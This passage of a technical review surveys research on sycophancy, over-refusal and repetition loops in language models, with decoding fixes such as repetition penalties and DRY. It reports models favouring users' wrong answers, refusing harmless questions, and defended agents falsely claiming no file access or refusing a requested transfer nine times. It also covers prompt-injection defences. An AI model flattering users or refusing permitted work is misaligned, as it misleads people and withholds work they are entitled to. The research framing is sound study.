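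*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. Further training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use a reward model, so imitating example conversations may teach some of the behaviour. When the user's objection named another answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

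Current reward models still favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

Chatbots may have become less sycophantic since OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy in Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The difference is small, and Anthropic was testing its own models.

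### When people want the cue

Removing a cue such as length or agreement from the reward can make answers worse, because longer answers can contain more information and a model should agree with a user who is right. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods for reducing length bias that lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

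Fein and colleagues reduced length bias in reward models by removing a single direction from the models' internal activity, with little loss of general accuracy. When they tried this on the bias toward agreement, they couldn't make the models resist wrong suggestions without also making them worse at accepting right ones or causing other problems.

An experiment can separate a cue from quality by changing only the cue and asking people to choose between the two versions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one cue, such as flattery or padding, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions are rewrites, comparing them cancels out some side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and of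 language models acting as judges.

The researchers counted how often a model chose the version with the cue and how often it disagreed with people on the same pair. Both numbers are necessary because a model and a person could each choose the flattering answer half the time and still disagree on every pair.

Reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but they disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, so people mostly shared this preference. For jargon and vague claims, reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. When the researchers retrained reward models with extra pairs in which the version with the cue was rejected, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Reliance on these cues therefore caused some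 of the disagreement, but most of it remained after retraining.

Rewriting an answer to change one cue can still change others. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids this by using real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. It selects pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. But a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so a second test is needed with pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

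People may also like an answer that confirms a false belief, so for factual questions it's better to check whether the answer is correct, as Fein and colleagues did. There is often no such check for tone and opinion, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive the answers.

### Refusals of harmless questions

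A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can learn to react to alarming words instead, if those words usually appear in the requests it should refuse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones and 200 dangerous questions for contrast. For example, asking how to "kill a Python process" is harmless because it means stopping a program, but asking how to "kill a person" is dangerous. A model that reacts only to "kill" will refuse both requests and one that never refuses will answer both, so a model has to take the object of the verb into account to get both right.

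Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, run with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. Its reply to "Where can I buy a can of coke?" described the request as harmful and illegal. It also refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, even though its reply mentioned video games, so it had detected the harmless context. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the questions, mostly those about fictional characters' private details.

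Röttger and colleagues conclude that models are too sensitive to particular words. The pattern of refusals fits this, but they didn't vary the training, so they can't show which training stage caused the sensitivity. The system prompt also contributed to the refusals, since Llama 2's full refusals fell to 14% without it.

Newer models do well on such questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic tests as close to saturated. On a harder test, OR-Bench-Hard, a separate input filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A filter can rely on shortcuts too, but its refusals don't show what the language model learned from preferences.

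Refusals remain common in some technical fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts in 55 of 60 trials, though the trials used only 12 different prompts, each repeated five times. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on text benchmarks. Fable 5 refused so many that it often ranked last of the four, although it scored highest on the questions it answered.

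In *GlobeBench* (2026), refusals fell from 80% for Claude Fable 5 to 41% for Fable 5.1, and from 64% for Opus 5 to 41% for Opus 5.5. Almost all the refusals cited restrictions on cybersecurity content. These rates don't measure how many of the refused items were harmless, so it's unclear how much of the drop is an improvement.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, provides the clearest recent sign of a superficial cue. In a task about the model's own autonomy, a safety filter refused 89% of requests to Opus 5.5 when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first, although the choice was the same. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. The filter's refusals came with no explanation, so their cause is unknown.

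### Agents that refuse ordinary tasks

An unnecessary refusal does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Agents read files, web pages and other material that may contain malicious instructions, and some developers train them to ignore those instructions. Li and Zhao (2026) tested how this training affects agents' ordinary work in *The Autonomy Tax*.

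The researchers compared three defences. StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data with special markers. SecAlign uses direct preference optimization on 30,000 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer does not follow a hidden instruction and the rejected one does. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of the same approach. The agents had up to ten steps for each of 97 tasks involving office files, messages, banking and travel.

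| Base model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

At the first step, the agent has seen only its instructions and the task, so suspicious material can't explain failures at that step. One task was to find a quarterly report in a folder. The undefended Llama model listed the files and found the report in two steps. The SecAlign version claimed that it couldn't access files, even though the prompt had given it tools to do so. After the first step, the researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results, so the completion rates also reflect how the agents reacted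 to those phrases.

The software that runs an agent usually treats a refusal as an error and prompts the model to try again. With SecAlign, the model often kept refusing until it ran out of steps. The SecAlign version of Mistral ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, compared with 49.5% for undefended Mistral. In a banking task, it checked the account balance correctly, then refused nine times in a row to make the transfer the user had asked for.

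These retries resemble the loops in Pipis and colleagues' graphs. Refusing is an easy action, and the software keeps returning the model to nearly the same decision. Li and Zhao also used greedy decoding, which makes an identical refusal more likely. They didn't test whether a higher temperature would stop the repeated refusals.

Li and Zhao attribute the failures to shortcut learning. This is plausible for SecAlign. In the example they give from its training data, the preferred answer is a refusal, and a model could learn to refuse whenever a task involves files. Researchers could test this directly by retraining the model with more preferred answers that ignore the hidden instruction and finish the task.

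The explanation fits StruQ less well. Most of its first-step failures were malformed commands rather than refusals, and on Llama it completed almost as many tasks as the undefended model. Only 23% of its first actions were valid, but it finished 41% of tasks within two steps, so many of those failures must have been easy to recover from.

Meta SecAlign completed only one percentage point fewer tasks than the undefended Llama 3, though the comparison isn't exact because Meta SecAlign builds on the slightly newer Llama 3.1. A model can therefore be trained to resist malicious instructions and still work as an agent, at least at 7 to 8 billion parameters, the only sizes Li and Zhao tested.

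## Experiments inside the network: which parts produce repetition

Xu and colleagues' evidence that looping models copy their own earlier text comes only from output probabilities, which can't show which parts of the network do the copying. To find those parts, some researchers recorded the network's internal activity while it repeated itself. Others switched parts off, amplified them or reversed their effect, then checked whether the repetition changed. Recordings alone are weak evidence of a cause, because once the text repeats, nearly everything the network computes from it repeats too.

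### Attention and induction heads

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes every token's vector separately with units called neurons, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel.

Each head computes a query $q$ for the current token and a key $k_i$ and a value for every token $i$ so far. The weight it gives to token $i$ is

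$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, so it collects information mainly from tokens whose keys match its query.

Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described heads that use this matching to copy. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. Suppose the text so far is "red fox blue owl red":

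1. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so "fox" carries the information that it follows "red".
2. At the second "red", the induction head's query matches tokens that follow "red", so most of its weight goes to "fox".
3. The head copies "fox" into its output, which makes "fox" more probable as the next token.
4. If the decoder chooses "fox", the same steps then favour "blue" and "owl". After "owl", they favour "red", and the text goes round again.

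This mechanism works for any tokens, which could explain why even Xu and colleagues' random strings reinforced themselves. It could also explain why the effect grows and then levels off. As an invented example, suppose a ten-token unit follows a 100-token prompt, and the head gives a matching token 100 times the weight of any other. The share of the head's attention on matching tokens is 48% after one copy, 63% after two, and 84% after ten. It can never exceed 92%, because each copy also adds nine tokens that don't match.

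### Different heads in similar loops

Induction heads may not explain every loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two ways of producing the same repeated text. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and had the models continue the text with greedy decoding. The 1.4-billion-parameter model repeated itself in 82% of cases. For each of these cases, they made a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated sequence, and the model continued the same loop.

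They then calculated how strongly each head's output favoured the token that continued the loop over its strongest rival. Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions. After ordinary text, their contribution rose sharply once the context contained two copies, as expected of heads that copy. Other heads differed between the conditions. One favoured the loop after ordinary text but favoured the rival after pasted copies, and another favoured the loop only after pasted copies.

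Mahaut and Franzon didn't switch off any heads, so their results can't show which ones the loops depended on. They found that the model was confident from the start after ordinary text but less confident at first after a pasted copy. Some of this difference comes from how they selected prompts, since they kept only ordinary prompts after which greedy decoding already produced the sequence. In the smallest Pythia model, the same two heads dominated in both conditions.

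### What changes during a loop

Duan and colleagues examined two of the reasoning models that looped on LoopBench. When a loop began, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply towards zero, meaning the model became almost certain of each token. They also compared the vectors for the same token, such as a "But" at the start of a paragraph, from one cycle to the next. In later cycles, the vectors were nearly identical in direction, with their cosine similarity approaching its maximum of 1.

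A simple classifier could distinguish the internal states in loops from those in normal reasoning with more than 99% accuracy. These findings describe loops well but say little about their cause, because nearly identical text should produce nearly identical states. *LoopGuard* gives part of the reason. In many models, attention depends on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. If the text repeats every $P$ tokens, the attention score $s_{t,i}$ from position $t$ to position $i$ is about the same as it was one cycle earlier:

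$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors in each sentence of a response and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. The response began to cycle through the same clusters while its sentences still differed in wording. The model was therefore making the same points in different words before it repeated itself verbatim, as OpenThinker3-1.5B did on the letter-pairing problem.

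Duan and colleagues also compared 50 looping samples with 50 others. Just before verbatim repetition began, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent and received an unusually large share of attention. The researchers conclude that this imbalance drives statement loops. But words that appear more often will naturally receive more attention in total, and the team didn't change the attention to see whether the loops stopped.

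Once a loop is under way, the model attends mostly to the first few tokens of the context and to the most recent ones, which are now all repetition. During generation, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. When *LoopGuard* detects a persistent loop, it deletes the repeated passage from this cache and keeps the start of the prompt, a small sample of the older text and some recent non-repeated tokens. This reduced the loop rate by more than 90 percentage points on a benchmark called LoopBench, which is unrelated to Duan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. The loops therefore depended on access to the repeated text, but the deletion affects every attention head at once, so it can't show which heads were responsible.

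### Predicting a loop before it starts

If a model's internal state changes before the wording repeats, a program could raise an alarm early. Duan and colleagues used their linear classifier to give each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is higher when the state looks more like a loop. They then added up the excess over a reference value $r$, the average score in answers that don't loop:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

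Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and four sentences score 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The running total after each sentence is 0, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.8. A single high score has little effect, but several in a row add up. The program raises an alarm only if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight reasoning models, this method gave warning of 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the verbatim repetition. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the answers that didn't loop. The test sets contained equal numbers of looping and non-looping answers, which makes the method look more useful than it would be in practice. If one answer in 100 loops, and a detector catches 75% of loops with a false-alarm rate of 30%, only about one alarm in 41 will be correct.

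Early warning also doesn't show that the detected state causes the loop. The scores may largely reflect phrases such as "But maybe I can try", which a program could count in the text without looking inside the network.

### Features and neurons linked to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models. Each text had at least 50 tokens before and after the repetition began. They identified neurons linked to repetition and showed that changing their activity changed the probability of repeated tokens.

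A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this by approximating a vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i$$

Each direction $W_i$ is called a feature, $f_i(x)$ is its activity, and $b$ is a constant vector. Adding a multiple of $W_i$ to the model's vector amplifies the feature.

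Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used this method on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To find the relevant layers, they used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how strongly each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most. They then amplified individual features in those layers and had the model generate text. If the text was repetitive enough, they called the feature a repetition feature.

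Amplifying repetition features increased repetition, while amplifying other features did not. This is weak evidence that the repetition features cause repetition, because Yao and colleagues had used the same test to choose them. Deactivating the features reduced repetition, which is better evidence, and Yao and colleagues report that doing so did not harm the models' performance. Their repetition score counts repeated single words, so it can also be high for text that has a small vocabulary but doesn't loop.

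### Editing neurons in Gemma 4

A team at EdgeRunner AI ran a more thorough test in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, using Google's Gemma 4 models. These models often loop when asked for long factual lists. When the smallest model, E2B, was asked to list the 88 constellations, it got most of the first 47 right, then answered "Volans" for the other 41.

To locate the parts involved, the team recorded a loop and set the output of each layer's attention or feed-forward part to zero in turn. In one of E2B's loops, the repeated word had a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the feed-forward part of layer 13 reduced this to 0.017, and zeroing parts of layers 14 and 15 had similar effects. The team then scored individual neurons with the formula

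$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\, \frac{\partial \log P(\text{loop token})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

where $a_n(p)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ at position $p$. The score estimates how much the log-probability of the loop token would change if the neuron's output were zero. A negative score means that the neuron supports the loop. Finally, the team edited the highest-ranked neurons, had the model write complete answers, and counted the loops.

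Tests on complete answers gave a different result from the first test. In E2B, editing neurons in layer 15 made the model settle on a different constellation, and the best edit was in layer 10. Zeroing one neuron there changed the probability of the repeated word by less than 0.0001 at the point measured, but reversing the sign of its output eliminated all 13 loops in a set of 128 answers. The team attributes this to the neuron's small effects adding up over hundreds of tokens. The layers that produce the repeated word are therefore not necessarily the best place to prevent the loop.

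But the team had used those 128 answers to choose the edit. On 96 new answers, the one-neuron edit reduced loops only from six to four, removing five and creating three. The table shows the team's final edits for each model.

| Model | Parts edited | Loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit | Loops in 96 new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
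| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

The 26B model has a different design, in which each layer sends a token through a few of its 128 small subnetworks, called experts. The team switched off 3 of the model's 3,840 experts.

All the loops in the new answers came from reworded versions of the original prompts, so the test gives little evidence about other tasks. The team also compared each edit with five random edits of the same kind and size. In E4B, and in 31B with its reasoning mode on, the chosen edit left fewer loops than any random one. In 26B, some random edits did as well or better. E2B's edit made the model's lists less complete, with coverage falling from 80% to 70%.

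### Why the largest edit needed so many neurons

The edits grew from two neurons in E2B to 1,062 in 31B. As a share of the feed-forward neurons, the 31B edit was about a hundred times larger than the edits in the two small models. One reason is that different prompts led 31B into different loops. When it listed episodes of the television series *Firefly*, it often got stuck repeating the title "The Message", while for *The Wire* it got stuck on "The Detail". The neurons supporting these two loops overlapped only partly.

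Before any edit, the 31B model looped in 13 of 64 answers with reasoning on. Editing only the neurons that ranked high for both series left 9 to 11 looping answers. Editing 1,000 neurons from the *Firefly* ranking together with 100 from the *Wire* ranking left none. Three models are too few to establish a general rule about size, and the team may have missed smaller edits that would also have worked.

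If switching off a neuron prevents more loops than random edits do, its output must have contributed to those loops. The neuron may not specialise in repetition, though, and the loop may be able to continue without it. When the team zeroed the three strongest loop-supporting neurons in layer 10 of E2B, four loops remained, on various constellations. Reversing a neuron's sign is weaker evidence about the cause, because it adds an opposite effect as well as removing the original one.

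The neuron rankings also varied from loop to loop. Even for two loops on the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. Editing a finished network also can't show why training gave a neuron its role, so errors in learning, as Pipis and colleagues propose, could still be the underlying reason.

### Correcting the same fact in circles

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often replaced one kind of loop with another. The team counted the outcomes of 48 answers to difficult prompts, before and after the edits, with no repetition penalty:

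| Outcome | 26B before | 26B after | 31B before | 31B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the same text or list item up to the limit | 17 | 10 | 26 | 12 |
| Kept correcting itself up to the limit | 17 | 29 | 6 | 26 |
| Finished | 14 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

In one answer, 31B generated thousands of tokens trying to name a single episode of *The Wire*. It proposed "The Detail", rejected it, wrote that it was looping, and started again. This is probably because the model can detect that a title is doubtful but can't retrieve the right one, so each correction leads to another doubtful answer. Editing the model to suppress repetition can't supply the missing fact.

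This explanation fits the results, but the team doesn't consider it established. Researchers could test it by putting the correct titles in the prompt and checking whether the model still repeats itself. E2B and E4B nearly always finished their answers, perhaps because they left a wrong title uncorrected and continued, but the team didn't test this either.

The team also switched off experts in 26B that were active during long stretches of self-correction. This removed late verbatim loops but caused new ones in five of eight answers to a request for a list of Pokémon. These experts probably also help with ordinary checking.

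Loop counts can make a remedy look more successful than it is. A further comparison on Qwen3.5-4B used 400 prompts selected because they might cause looping. An edit to 100 neurons reduced the number of loops from 181 to 104, while training with FTPO reduced it to zero. But 113 of the 181 answers that had looped before FTPO still ran to the length limit. FTPO also depends on its training data. On E4B, where the team could generate only about a tenth as many training pairs, FTPO left the number of loops unchanged at 18 out of 96.

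### Repetition in diffusion language models

All of these models write one token at a time, so each repeated word becomes context for the next. Continuous diffusion language models instead start with random numbers at every position in a text, gradually refine all the positions together, and convert the result into words only at the end. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* that such models can repeat themselves too.

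The researchers studied texts that ELF, a recent family of these models, wrote without a prompt. In the smallest version, 7.3% of the 4-grams in a text were duplicates on average. Only 5% of a set of BBC articles exceeded the researchers' threshold of 1.92%, compared with 90% of the model's texts. GPT-2 perplexity, a common measure of quality on which lower scores are better, was lower for the more repetitive texts, so it would have hidden the problem.

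ELF uses self-conditioning, in which the model's estimate of the finished text at one step becomes part of its input at the next. The researchers varied the strength of this feedback from zero to full and kept the other settings fixed. Repetition rose with the strength of the feedback, which is good evidence that self-conditioning causes repetition in ELF. A separate model trained without self-conditioning produced almost no repetition.

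To explain how, Zhang and colleagues model the estimates as settling towards a fixed point. Let $u_k$ be the average estimate at step $k$ and $u_\infty$ the point it approaches. Near that point,

$$u_k - u_\infty = \sum_i \mu_i^k\, c_i\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ are directions, $c_i$ is the initial deviation along each one, and $\mu_i$ is the fraction that remains after each step. If one direction has $\mu$ = 0.9 and another 0.5, then after ten steps 35% of the first deviation remains but only 0.1% of the second. The slowest direction soon accounts for nearly all of what is left. In ELF, texts whose feedback pointed further along this direction were more repetitive.

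To turn this correlation into an intervention, the researchers generated 4,096 texts, compared the average feedback in the most and least repetitive quarters, and used the difference as a repetition direction. Subtracting that direction at every step reduced duplicate 4-grams from 7.3% to 4.5%, while a grammar score hardly changed. Random directions and directions computed from shuffled repetition labels did not reliably reduce repetition. The method also worked in two other diffusion models, LangFlow and Plaid, with a direction computed separately for each. But 74% of ELF's texts still exceeded the threshold for repetitive text, so the repetition must also depend on something else. Reducing the feedback more broadly removed more repetition but often lowered quality.

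## Decoding experiments: what samplers and penalties fix and what they damage

When a model repeats itself, people often try changing the decoding settings first, because this is much easier than retraining the model or editing its neurons, which require access to its parameters. A decoder can lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text, or give less probable tokens a better chance. Neither change distinguishes a loop from repetition that the task requires, such as the brackets in a computer program, which causes many of their side effects.

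### Penalties on repeated tokens

Suppose a token has already appeared $c$ times and has a raw score of $z$. The three standard penalties replace $z$ with a new score $z'$:

| Penalty | New score |
|---|---|
| Presence | $z' = z - \beta$ |
| Frequency | $z' = z - \alpha c$ |
| Multiplicative | $z' = z/\theta$ if $z \geq 0$, and $z' = \theta z$ if $z < 0$ |

Most software for running models labels the multiplicative penalty "repetition penalty". It needs separate rules for positive and negative scores because dividing a negative score by a number above 1 would bring it closer to zero and make the token more probable.

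However, the penalty's effect depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary because adding the same number to every score leaves the unpenalized probabilities unchanged. Suppose a repeated token has a score of 10 and the only other candidate, a new token, has a score of 8. The repeated token has a probability of 0.88, and a penalty of 1.3 lowers this to 0.42. If both scores were 12 lower, at −2 and −4, the probability would still be 0.88 before the penalty but 0.80 after it.

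Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, ran five models twice under greedy decoding, adding 5 to every score in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. With a multiplicative penalty of 1.3, 58% to 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs, while with a presence penalty none did. The percentages are high partly because two texts rarely agree again once they have diverged, but in four of the models the texts typically diverged within the first ten tokens. A multiplicative penalty that works well on one model may therefore be too strong or too weak on another.

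The same penalty can ruin structured output. JSON, a common data format, requires repeating the same brackets, commas and quotation marks. Hollows had a 7-billion-parameter coding model write JSON for 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3.

A short calculation explains the sudden drop. If a required bracket has a positive score $z$ and leads a new token by a gap $g$, the new token overtakes it when

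$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

With a score of 20, the limit is 1.8 at a penalty of 1.1 and 4.6 at 1.3. At 1.1, greedy decoding drops the bracket only if it was less than about 6 times as probable as its rival, whereas at 1.3 it drops even a bracket that was almost 100 times as probable.

Applying the penalty to log-probabilities removes the dependence on the zero point, because it changes a probability $p$ to $p^\theta$ before rescaling. With $\theta = 1.3$, this restored the rate of valid JSON to 97%, but it barely affects a well-established loop, because a probability of 0.99 only falls to 0.987. On six of seven models, Hollows found no setting of this version that suppressed repetition as much as the ordinary penalty did at 1.3.

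Penalties can damage program code in a similar way. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tested Gemma 4 E4B by requesting a long Rust program 30 times. At a penalty of 1.30, 22 answers ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of them contained corrupted code. One answer used an invented command, "writable!", after the penalty had made the correct "writeln!" less probable. Stock phrases also changed, such as "I cannot help with that", which became "I cannot help with thus". The code was unaffected at 1.15, and the 31B model showed no damage at any setting. The test used only one programming prompt, so it shows that the damage can happen, but not how common it is.

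### Banning phrases and comparing meanings

A ban on repeated n-grams gives zero probability to any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. With $n$ = 4 and one token per word, an article could contain "the New York Times" only once. The ban makes long verbatim loops impossible, but it also blocks repeated quotations, formulas and table headings. *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that a ban lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 92.1% to 81.2%.

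Contrastive search compares the model's internal vectors instead of matching words. Su, Lan and colleagues introduced it in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022). The decoder takes the $k$ most probable tokens, the set $V^{(k)}$, and chooses

$$x_t = \underset{v \in V^{(k)}}{\arg\max}\;\Bigl[(1-\alpha)\,p(v \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \max_{j<t} s(h_v, h_{x_j})\Bigr]$$

where $h$ is a token's vector and $s$ is cosine similarity. A candidate therefore loses points if its vector is close to that of any earlier token. With $\alpha$ = 0, the method is the same as greedy decoding.

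Suppose the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.98, while another token has 0.03 and 0.3. With $\alpha$ = 0.6, the loop token scores −0.21 and the other −0.17, so the decoder picks the other token and leaves the loop. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the scores are −0.02 and −0.14, and the loop continues. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't keep growing as the loop goes on.

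Contrastive search also depends on isotropy, which is how evenly the model's vectors spread out in different directions. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022), a follow-up, examines this relationship. If the vectors all point roughly the same way, every candidate gets about the same penalty, and the decoder again behaves much like greedy decoding.

### The dispute over min-p

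Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least $\beta$ times that of the top token. In the soup example, "good" has a probability of 0.40, so with $\beta$ = 0.3 the cut-off is 0.12 and the decoder keeps "good", "cold" and "too". If "good" had a probability of 0.90, the cut-off would be 0.27 and no other token could pass it. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and reported better quality and diversity than with top-p, especially at high temperatures.

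Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence and disagreed. The original analysis of the human ratings left out the scores for plain sampling, which were a third of the total. It also pooled every setting into a single statistical test, although it claimed that min-p was better in all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests, comparing min-p with two other samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, but after a correction for running 12 tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant.

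Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study. Min-p did better than the other samplers in some conditions, but its own scores were higher at lower temperatures, where it had no clear advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K on a range of open models at 31 temperatures, testing the same number of settings for each sampler. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others, although it did better on two of 12 models when they changed the prompt format. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim about how many software projects had adopted the method.

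The reanalysis suggests that min-p helps mainly at temperatures that few people have reason to use. It doesn't prove that the samplers are equally good, because the correction for multiple tests is strict and 53 raters could miss a small difference. The dispute is about quality and diversity rather than loops, which occur about as often with min-p as with top-p.

### How DRY works

To apply DRY, the penalty on continuing an earlier passage, the decoder finds for each candidate token the longest match between the end of the text and an earlier passage that the candidate followed. If the match has $n$ tokens, the new score is

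$$z' = z - \lambda\, b^{\,n-a} \quad \text{if } n \geq a$$

and otherwise the score stays the same. The defaults are $\lambda$ = 0.8, $b$ = 1.75 and $a$ = 2.

Suppose each word or full stop is one token, and the text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat on". The last four tokens match the first four, and "the" came next the first time, so "the" now gets a penalty of 0.8 × 1.75², or 2.45. That would lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.62. If the decoder still chooses "the" and keeps repeating the sentence, the penalty rises to 4.29 for "mat", 7.50 for the full stop and 13.1 for another "The". A penalty of 13.1 would reduce a probability of 0.9999 to about 0.02. In a new sentence, "mat" would carry no penalty unless the words before it also matched.

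DRY's inventor and four colleagues evaluated it in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, published in August 2026. On three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they measured how often the chosen token extended a match of at least four tokens. This happened at 12.4% of steps without a penalty, 8.3% with a multiplicative penalty and 6.5% with DRY. A placebo that penalised random tokens equally often left the rate at 12.1%, so DRY's reduction came from targeting matches. In a blind comparison, people judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of pairs, worse in 7% and tied in the rest.

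The main measure counts the event that DRY penalises, so it favours DRY. The average stretch of text without a loop was 100 tokens without a penalty, 107 with DRY and 137 with the multiplicative penalty. The answers also had at most 256 tokens, and the decoder used a temperature of 1 with no truncation, settings at which loops can't lock. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about the long, locked loops that cause the most trouble.

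### Where DRY stops working

DRY's sequence breakers, the characters that end a match, such as line breaks and colons, protect formatting. In a test on structured text, DRY penalised format-required tokens at 1.2% of steps with sequence breakers and 28.4% without them.

But breakers also cap the penalty, at a level that Chen and Wang calculated. If the longest breaker-free run in a loop is $g$ tokens, the match can't be longer than $g - 1$, however often the loop repeats. With the default settings, the penalty can't exceed $0.8 \times 1.75^{\,g-3}$, and it is zero if $g$ is 2 or less. A model that keeps writing "Status: ok" on a new line may never incur a penalty.

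To test this, Chen and Wang took 40 sentences for each of eleven models, inserted a colon after every $g$ tokens, and repeated the result. They then counted how many loops that locked under top-p at 0.9 stayed locked when they added DRY.

| Tokens between colons | Largest possible penalty | Loops still locked under DRY |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 387 of 387 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 392 of 398 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 385 of 410 |
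| 6 | 4.29 | 249 of 407 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 1 of 415 |
| 12 | 123 | 0 of 412 |

With semicolons, which aren't breakers, none of the 2,843 loops stayed locked, so the breakers must cause the locking rather than the extra punctuation.

Text that the models wrote freely showed the same pattern. In 1,780 outputs from three models, the default settings produced 233 loops, and adding DRY reduced this to 109. Every loop with a breaker-free run of eight or more tokens disappeared, but the number with shorter runs hardly changed (110 before, 109 after). Loops with runs of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83, because when DRY stops one loop, the model can start another that DRY can't stop.

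### Counting recurrences

Chen and Wang's revision adds a penalty that ignores breakers. It counts how many times the last 24 tokens have already occurred with the same next token. If this count $c$ is at least 2, the penalty is

$$0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2}$$

and the decoder applies whichever is larger, this or DRY's own. The penalty starts at 0.8 and reaches 21.6 when $c$ is 5. For a loop of ten tokens, that happens after about eight copies.

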